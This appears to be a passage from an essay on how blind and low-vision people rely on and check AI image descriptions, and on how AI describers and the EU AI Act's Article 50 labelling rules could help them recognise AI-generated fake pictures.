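The American Foundation for the Blind has the best recent figures on how much blind people depend on AI descriptions. Between July and October 2025, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally, including 368 who were blind or had low vision (*The AI Quagmire*, 2026). *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analyses the answers about image descriptions, including those from 290 blind and low-vision people who used such descriptions.

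Of those 290 people, 51% used AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Nearly all (93%) used them to read text, and 78% used them for photos that they or other people had taken. Among all users, including sighted people, 65% rated the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate and only 1% rated them not at all accurate. Disabled users, including blind users, gave higher ratings than people without disabilities.

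In the survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind people can't check the descriptions by looking and may use them for riskier tasks. Blind users also use AI describers far more often, which gives them more chances to encounter a bad error, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The figures also leave out anyone hurt by a mistake they never discovered.

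One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication. The answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant noticed the error because a tube doesn't contain tablets, and now always confirms such things with a person. If the tool had doubled the number of daily applications instead, nothing would have sounded wrong. Another participant found serious mistakes in an AI reading of tax forms only by checking with a person.

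A good fake gets a description that sounds sensible, so it is more like the wrong number of applications than the tablets. The survey report has no figure for how often people check what they hear, but interview studies show how they do it.

### Beans, corn and a summit handshake

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in autumn 2023 for *Misfitting With AI*. All but one were totally blind or had only some light perception. Everyone used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven had access to Be My AI. Many had learned what the apps get wrong by trying them where a mistake would do no harm. One person used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. Others automatically corrected common mistakes, such as "dot corn" for "dot com".

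The table shows the main ways they checked an answer, and how well each would work for a fake picture found online.

| Method | Example from the interviews | For a fake picture online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking again | One person asked Be My AI whether a "hiking pole" was really a white cane, and it stuck to its answer | Easy, but a changed answer may be no better |
| Comparing apps | Two apps disagreed over whether an object was a clock or a hat | Catches bad descriptions, but misses many fakes |
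| Using other senses | One person shook cans to tell beans from corn | Doesn't work |
| Asking a sighted person | One person asked a colleague whether the staff room really had a vending machine | Works for obvious fakes |
| Testing the answer | One person rang the phone extension that Be My AI had read out, and reached someone else's line | Works if other sources cover the same event |

Most of these methods test whether the description matches the picture, but a description of a fake can also be accurate. If three apps all describe two leaders shaking hands at a summit, the user can be fairly sure that the picture shows a handshake but has learned almost nothing about whether the leaders met. Searching for other reports of the summit would help much more for that.

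Blind users can't check an online picture by touch or smell, because all they can touch or smell is the phone. Software can make a limited kind of touch possible. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites ImageExplorer, which lets users explore a picture by touch in several layers of detail and left blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. But the user still depends on a describer, because the software has to identify what is under their finger.

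Taking more photographs doesn't help with an online picture either, because it has only one angle. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of six interviewees who took three or four pictures of an object from different angles and believed the answer "bottle" if it came up three times. Another interviewee liked to ask "are you sure?" and recalled an app changing its description of a shirt from red to maroon after a closer look. The question can help with a shirt's color, but it gives the model no new evidence about where a picture came from. It would be better to ask what the writing on the flags spells, or whether the file contains an AI mark.

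Sighted people can point out a malformed hand in a picture, and a friend may recognise a place or a face. But they can also be fooled, and may sound just as sure when they're wrong. Help also depends on who is around. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) places AI tools among the other apps, people and circumstances that make access easier or harder.

Many blind people rely on other people, not AI, for help with the things that matter most. The 19 people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) were happy to use AI to draft emails but preferred a person for financial or medical information. Dey and colleagues point out that this works only if people can tell in advance which questions will be important. They also found that checking was easiest when people already knew something about the subject, so it was hardest when they most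 needed the description.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind software professionals that draws on earlier interviews, reports that people decide whether to check an answer partly by how believable it seems. This is a sensible way to catch misread labels but a poor way to catch a hoax, because the hoaxer tries to make the picture believable.

### The wording of a caption

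People may also check less often than they tell interviewers. One of the six Twitter users MacLeod and colleagues observed for their 2017 study said she never retweeted a photo without having her daughter look at it. But she then said she would probably have retweeted the Hillary Clinton picture, which she thought showed a skateboarder.

The researchers followed up with an online experiment on whether different wording would make people more sceptical. They gave 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users ten tweets with automatic captions and warned them that the captions might be wrong. Each caption included a statement of confidence, which came in one of four styles:

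| | Stressing that the caption is right | Stressing that it may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" |
| In words | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

Some captions fitted their tweets, and others clashed with them, like the one about the skateboarder. Participants who heard the wording that stressed error trusted the clashing captions less, rating them 1.8 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.0 for the other wording. They also found these captions less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 out of 5 against 3.8), but found the fitting captions slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Whether the statement used numbers or words made no significant difference.

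These effects are small, and the captions were much cruder than today's. Still, the wording seems to have made people more discerning without making them suspicious of everything. MacLeod and colleagues concluded that captions should stress the chance of error.

The result is less encouraging for fakes, because the wording changed people's trust only when the caption clashed with the tweet, and a description of a good fake fits the story around it. "I could be wrong" probably wouldn't make anyone doubt the summit handshake. The describer has to give listeners a specific reason for doubt.

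### Nine descriptions of the same picture

Showing where AI models disagree can give blind users a reason to doubt a description. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind people, some of whom had light perception. The researchers ran three AI models three times each on nine difficult images. For each image, participants got a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a combined description with a summary of what the models agreed and disagreed about. They had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable.

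Participants flagged an average of 0.5 claims per image with a single description and 2.6 with the combined version. Excluding matters of opinion, total correct flags rose from 18 to 91 and wrong flags from 5 to 13, so the share of flags that were wrong fell from 22% to 13%. One participant wrongly suspected a claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

When they had only one description, some participants judged it by its tone. Words like "appears to be" made them suspicious. One person found the description of a chart very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", even though that description was among those with the most factual errors. Tone would be a better guide if a describer hedged only where there were real grounds for doubt, but it would be useless if every sentence were hedged.

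This method wouldn't catch most fakes, since nine accurate descriptions of a fake will agree about what is in it. Asking several models whether the picture is genuine may not help either, because they can all miss the same fakes, as they did with faces from Gemini 3. But a describer could use the same format for different kinds of evidence. It could say, "The file has no AI mark, but the writing on the flags isn't in any language," so that the listener knows what it checked and where the results conflict.

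### Evidence that a listener can use

Some evidence is hard to use without sight. In *Trying to Piece It Together*, Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025) studied software that hides private things in a photo before an app sends it to a describer. They asked blind people whether an object's colour, size or distance would help them tell if the software had hidden the wrong thing, and most thought it would not. Colour meant little to some people who had been blind from birth, and many different objects are the same size. Participants preferred the names of objects, any text or logos, and nearby objects, which they could compare with what they knew of the room.

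The usual signs of an AI picture can also be hard for a blind listener to check. "The lighting looks unnatural" is impossible to check without sight and hard to imagine. "The lectern says 'Untied Nations'" is much better, because the listener can ask the app to spell out the words, try another app or decide that it was only a reading error. Six fingers are also easy to understand without sight. If waxy skin is the only evidence, the describer should mention it but explain that smooth skin is common in edited photographs.

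A warning also has to convey how sure the describer is, and blind people disagree about how. In the 2024 interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, some people wanted percentages. One, whose app had called a cat a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have suggested that something about the fur was misleading. Another objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy without the original to compare against. A third only cared whether the app worked. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five people preferred hearing which model made each claim, four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases like "well-supported", and four wanted no indication of support.

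The objection to percentages is especially strong for fakes, because models have called fake documents real with more than 95% confidence. A describer should give a number only if someone has tested how often such numbers are right. Otherwise, "may be" and "probably" are more honest. It should also be able to answer "I can't tell". Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on AI assistants for blind people, that declining to act or asking for more evidence matters as much as producing a plan, because users often can't verify the answer and mistakes can be serious. They are mainly concerned with situations such as street crossings, but a guess about a news photo can also do harm.

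All this has to fit into a few seconds of speech. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed wanted a short description first and then an option to say "tell me more". For the summit picture, a describer could say:

"Two men in suits shake hands in front of flags. The image may be AI-generated, because 'United Nations' is misspelled as 'Untied Nations' on the lectern. You can ask for more detail."

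A listener who asks could then hear that the file has no AI mark, that a search found no other pictures of the meeting, and how often the app wrongly suspects real photographs. Nobody seems to have tested a warning like this with blind people. The idea is based on evidence about captions, where the risk was a wrong description, and people may react differently to a warning that the picture itself may be fake.

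### On request or by default

Blind people's dependence on describers is a good argument for having describers warn them about fake pictures without being asked. A sighted person might notice the misspelling on the lectern while reading the story, but a blind person who doesn't suspect the picture has no reason to ask about it.

The same dependence makes a wrong warning harder to reject, and wrong warnings would be common where fakes are rare. Warnings also raise the question of who decides which pictures to doubt. Participants in *Trying to Piece It Together* strongly rejected automatic prompts to hide things in their photos, which they saw as potentially coercive. A warning is milder because the listener still gets the whole description, but repeated warnings about a family's photographs are still intrusive.

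Giving the evidence along with the verdict solves part of this problem. Snyder wanted listeners to draw their own conclusions, and someone who hears about the lectern can still do so after hearing the describer's opinion. But repeated bad warnings are tiresome even when they come with evidence, so users also need to control when they hear them.

They would probably choose different settings. One of the Twitter users in the 2017 study preferred more information, even if some of it was wrong, because he could decide whether to trust it. Another preferred less information, as long as she could rely on it. Dey and colleagues suggest a more cautious mode for important tasks, which the user could switch on or the context could trigger. The shopkeeper could have warnings on for customers' photographs and off for his family album. The context would sometimes have to trigger the cautious mode, because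 people can't always tell beforehand when a mistake will matter.

An app still needs a default setting, and many people will never change it. It makes sense for that default to include reading out platform labels and hidden AI marks, since they are rarely wrong if the describer words them carefully. Judgments from appearance are much less reliable, so an app should normally wait for the user to ask for them, unless the evidence is strong or the picture is offered as proof of something. Turning off these judgments shouldn't remove the visible evidence from the description. A user who never wants to hear "this may be AI-generated" should still hear that the lectern says "Untied Nations", because sighted people can read it.

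## The European Union's accessible labels for deepfakes

The person who made a picture usually knows whether AI made it, but a describer has to work it out. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required many people who make pictures with AI to tell their audience. Blind users could learn that a picture is AI-made from a notice meant for everyone, without relying on a describer's judgment.

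### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

Article 50 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one for anything other than purely private purposes. If an advertising agency uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a model in a subway station, OpenAI is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Three paragraphs of the article matter for pictures:

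1. **Paragraph 2** requires the provider to put a mark in the picture that software can read, and to make sure that people can check for it. This is a hidden mark.
2. **Paragraph 4** requires the deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the picture, if it is a deepfake.
3. **Paragraph 5** requires this information to be "clear and distinguishable", to reach people by the time they first encounter the picture, and to meet "the applicable accessibility requirements".

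Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to perceive the label without any special tool or extra step, so the agency can't rely on OpenAI's hidden mark for disclosure.

The law's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of a woman who was never born can count. New pictures of Aitana Lopez would therefore very probably need a label if her account regularly earns money. So would an AI picture that makes a product look better than it is. A picture can be a deepfake even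 if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Small edits, such as correcting the colour or removing a passer-by, generally don't count.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start adding hidden marks. Deployers got no extra time and had to label new deepfakes from August. Deepfakes made before then need no label, although the European Commission encourages people who still circulate them to add one.

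A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small business, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, including a blind person whose screen reader can't find a label.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 50 doesn't specify what a label should look or sound like. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code published on 10 June, supplies the detail. In July, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

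Providers that sign the Code agree to mark pictures with both signed data in the file and a watermark in the pixels, because neither method is reliable enough alone. They also agree to offer a free tool that checks for both. Where EU accessibility law applies, disabled people must be able to use the tool. It has to present its results in terms ordinary people can understand and, where feasible, indicate whether a result comes from the file data, the watermark or an analysis of the picture itself. Gemini's replies about videos can leave this unclear.

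One company's checker often can't recognise another company's watermark. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark checks work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared tool or a signal in the picture that indicates which checker to use. They must also give access to outside developers, including those who make describing apps.

Bontcheva and colleagues judged software that looks for signs of AI in unmarked pictures too immature to meet the law's requirements, and let companies restrict its results to verified experts. The restriction is reasonable for a public tool, because such software can flag many genuine pictures as AI-generated. But it leaves a blind person without a judgment they might want to ask for, while a sighted person can at least inspect the picture.

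The main measure for deployers is an icon with the capital letters "AI". The EU offers free versions, including one with the word "generated" and one with "modified". The versions with a word were clearer in user tests in several member states. The Code's account of the tests covers whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons, but doesn't mention screen readers.

Its accessibility measures are more specific. Deployers that sign agree to provide accessible labels in line with EU law, and the Code lists several ways to do so:

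- audio descriptions or other cues that stand in for a visual label
- labels that work with screen readers and that other assistive technology can detect
- high-contrast icons for people with some sight
- vibrations for deaf people when the deepfake is only sound

An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders in longer recordings where appropriate. The EU's planned audio icon is not yet available. For a video, a spoken notice can supplement the visual label but not replace it.

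People must also be able to notice the label without clicking anything or paying sustained attention. YouTube's old hidden notice would fail this test, and Instagram's rotating label probably would too.

The Code prefers the icon to be part of the picture itself, which creates a problem for blind users. Screen readers can't read an icon in the pixels, so the publisher has to repeat the notice as text. A screenshot keeps the icon but usually loses the text. Blind people who come across the screenshot therefore get the notice only if a describer reads out the icon instead of treating it as decoration.

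Publishers of films, satire and other evidently creative works have a lighter duty, which lets them put the notice where it won't spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could carry the notice in the credits. Blind filmgoers would then need the audio description to include that part of the credits. The Code requires these notices to be accessible, so a describer who runs short of time should keep the notice and cut something else.

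### Who has signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. The providers' section had 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The deployers' section had 219, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and several news sites. None of those four technology companies signed the deployers' section, and neither did any large social platform.

That may not reflect bad faith, because a platform that only carries other people's posts is not a deployer, so the labelling duty doesn't apply to it. But blind people encounter many labels on platforms, and the companies that control how those labels work with screen readers haven't made the Code's commitments on accessible labels. Alibaba and Midjourney don't appear in either section, but they must still mark their pictures if they offer their generators in the EU.

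It's too early to judge how well the marks work. Tech Policy Press points out that there are no common standards for evaluating them yet, so companies will at first rely largely on their own tests.

### One notice for everyone

Labelling at the source avoids much of the argument between the parity principle and the compensatory view. Sighted people can read the label, so a describer that follows the parity principle has to pass it on. The label also tells blind people about fakes that they couldn't have recognised from a description, which is the protection that supporters of the compensatory view want. Because both groups get the same notice, nobody has to decide whether blind people should be told more than sighted people.

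Labelling also works where visual judgment fails, because the agency that made a picture knows how it was made and doesn't need to examine the skin or fingers. False alarms should be rare for the same reason. But unlabelled fakes could still do most of the harm, since people who want to deceive are the least likely to label their pictures.

Even a perfect label covers only a picture's origin, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label isn't meant to show whether people should trust the content.

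Paragraph 5 also guarantees less accessibility than its wording suggests. According to the European Commission, Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements. A publisher has to check whether other laws apply, mainly the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public bodies' websites and apps, and the European Accessibility Act, which covers certain consumer products and services, including online shops.

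Blind shoppers therefore have one of the strongest claims to an accessible label. If a shop uses an AI picture that makes a coat look better than it is, the picture can count as a deepfake, and accessibility law will often apply to the shop's website. An influencer who posts the same picture may fall outside both accessibility laws.

A blind follower could still argue that the influencer's label isn't "clear", which the European Commission interprets to mean that the people concerned, including disabled people, can notice, understand and access the information. A label that a screen reader can't reach arguably fails that test, whether or not a separate accessibility law applies. This appears to conflict with the statement that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to say that every label has to be accessible in substance, but detailed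 technical standards bind only the publishers that other laws cover. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

An influencer can use a platform's own labelling tool only if the label is clear, and she remains responsible for the result. She has no control over how easily a screen reader finds Instagram's label, but she can put "AI-generated image" at the start of the alt text, which takes a few seconds and also helps if the platform's label fails.

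Article 50 doesn't require describers to pass the label on. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms and others that pass on AI content to preserve its marks and labels. The same reasoning applies to an app that turns a picture into words, because leaving out the label removes it for the listener. AI-written alt text doesn't need a hidden mark of its own, because the European Commission considers alt text and captions too short to fall under paragraph 2.

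### Pictures that escape the label

The duty to label depends on who made the picture, whether they used AI and how realistic the result is. The table applies these tests to some familiar cases.

| Picture | Must the publisher label it? | Must it carry a hidden mark? | What else could help a blind listener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agency's AI picture of a model in a subway station | Yes | Yes | Making sure that the screen reader reaches the label |
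| A private person's AI picture of a flooded station | No | Yes | A describer that checks for marks |
| A professional hoaxer's picture, made with a model on his own computer | Yes, but he won't | Possibly not | Visible cues, or a search for other reports |
| An old photograph of a flood, posted as last night's | No | No | A search for earlier copies |
| The embracing Davids, made without AI | No | No | A description that mentions the alteration |
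| An AI cartoon of a historical event | No | Yes | A description that includes the word "cartoon" |

The exemption for private users is broad. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. That person has no duty to label them, however many people see them. The exemption ends when the activity is professional or regularly brings in money. A news site that republishes a private person's fake isn't a deployer either, because it didn't use the AI system, but other laws or professional rules may still require it to add a label.

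The exemption for personal images leaves blind users worse off than sighted ones, because neither group gets a label and only sighted people can look for errors such as a malformed hand. There are still good reasons not to fine people for leaving these images unlabelled, and the hidden mark could make up for the disadvantage, since the provider must add one even to personal images.

However, the law gives people access to hidden marks only when they look for them. Paragraph 5 requires information by the time of "first exposure", which for hidden marks the European Commission interprets as the moment when someone decides to check a picture and opens the tool. A blind shopkeeper who receives an AI picture of a broken mug therefore has to become suspicious before he can learn of any hidden mark. A describer that checked every customer's picture automatically would give him more than the law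 guarantees anyone, so justifying it still requires the compensatory view.

Publishers who intend to deceive are a harder problem. The law covers them if they act professionally, even from outside the EU, as long as they could foresee that people in the EU would see the fake. Posting it on the open internet meets that last condition. But enforcement requires someone to identify the publisher, and a notice is too late if it comes after the election or the refund. A hoaxer can also avoid the hidden mark, because Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to people who release a bare model, which is only one component of a system. The Commission only encourages them to build in marks.

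Article 50 doesn't apply to the old flood photograph, because no AI was involved. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers a little more. It lists prominent labels on deceptive images generated or manipulated with any tool among the steps that the largest platforms can take against serious risks. That could cover a convincing forgery made with ordinary editing software, but it doesn't cover a genuine photograph with a false caption.

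### Unrealistic pictures that sound real

The law also leaves out pictures that look too unrealistic to mislead anyone. The European Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese. These cause blind people little trouble, because descriptions of them sound absurd too. Another of the Commission's examples, an AI cartoon based on an existing image of a historical event, is more likely to mislead them, because a description such as "Soldiers raise a flag over a ruined building" could fit either the cartoon or a photograph.

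A fake photograph with an obvious mistake raises a similar problem. Suppose a company publishes an AI picture of two leaders shaking hands, and one of them has six fingers. The company might argue that the picture isn't a deepfake because no one would take it for a real photograph. But a blind reader who is told only that the leaders are shaking hands in front of some flags has no reason to doubt that the photograph is real.

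The guidelines could help because publishers have to consider the diverse audience they can reasonably expect, rather than whether a picture would fool an average person. It may be enough that the picture would mislead one part of that audience. The European Commission mentions children, the elderly and other people with less knowledge of AI or of the world in general.

Blind people don't fit that list, because they lack the visual evidence rather than the knowledge to interpret it. A company could also point out that the guidelines mention disabled people when explaining how clear a label must be, but not when explaining which pictures need one. However, the instruction to consider a diverse audience is general, and the groups named seem to be cases where it is especially important. Blind people are a foreseeable part of any public website's audience. The Commission named the other groups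 because they may be easier to mislead, and that reason also applies to a blind reader of the handshake picture.

The legal test is whether the picture would falsely appear authentic, and in this case the description makes it seem so, so it matters where the description comes from. Publishers have to assess the picture as a whole, including the environment in which they present it, and the company's own alt text is arguably part of that environment. If the company wrote "President X shakes hands with Prime Minister Y" and left out the sixth finger, it can hardly claim that the fake was obvious to everyone. The company has less control over what a reader's app will say, so holding it responsible for the app's omissions would be harder.

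The instruction therefore plausibly applies to the handshake picture, though this isn't stated directly in the guidelines. It probably doesn't apply to the cartoon. A deepfake has to resemble something real or plausible and also seem authentic, and the diverse audience matters only when judging whether it seems authentic. Resemblance depends on comparing the picture with its subject, whoever is looking. The Commission lists the historical cartoon as outside the definition, even though a cartoon can resemble a real politician.

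A describer who says "a cartoon of soldiers raising a flag" tells a blind listener what any sighted person can see and removes most of the danger, so the law doesn't need to be stretched to cover the cartoon. The handshake picture is worth labelling even if the company's lawyers think it falls outside the law, because the company already knows that the leaders never met and adding the label takes almost no effort.
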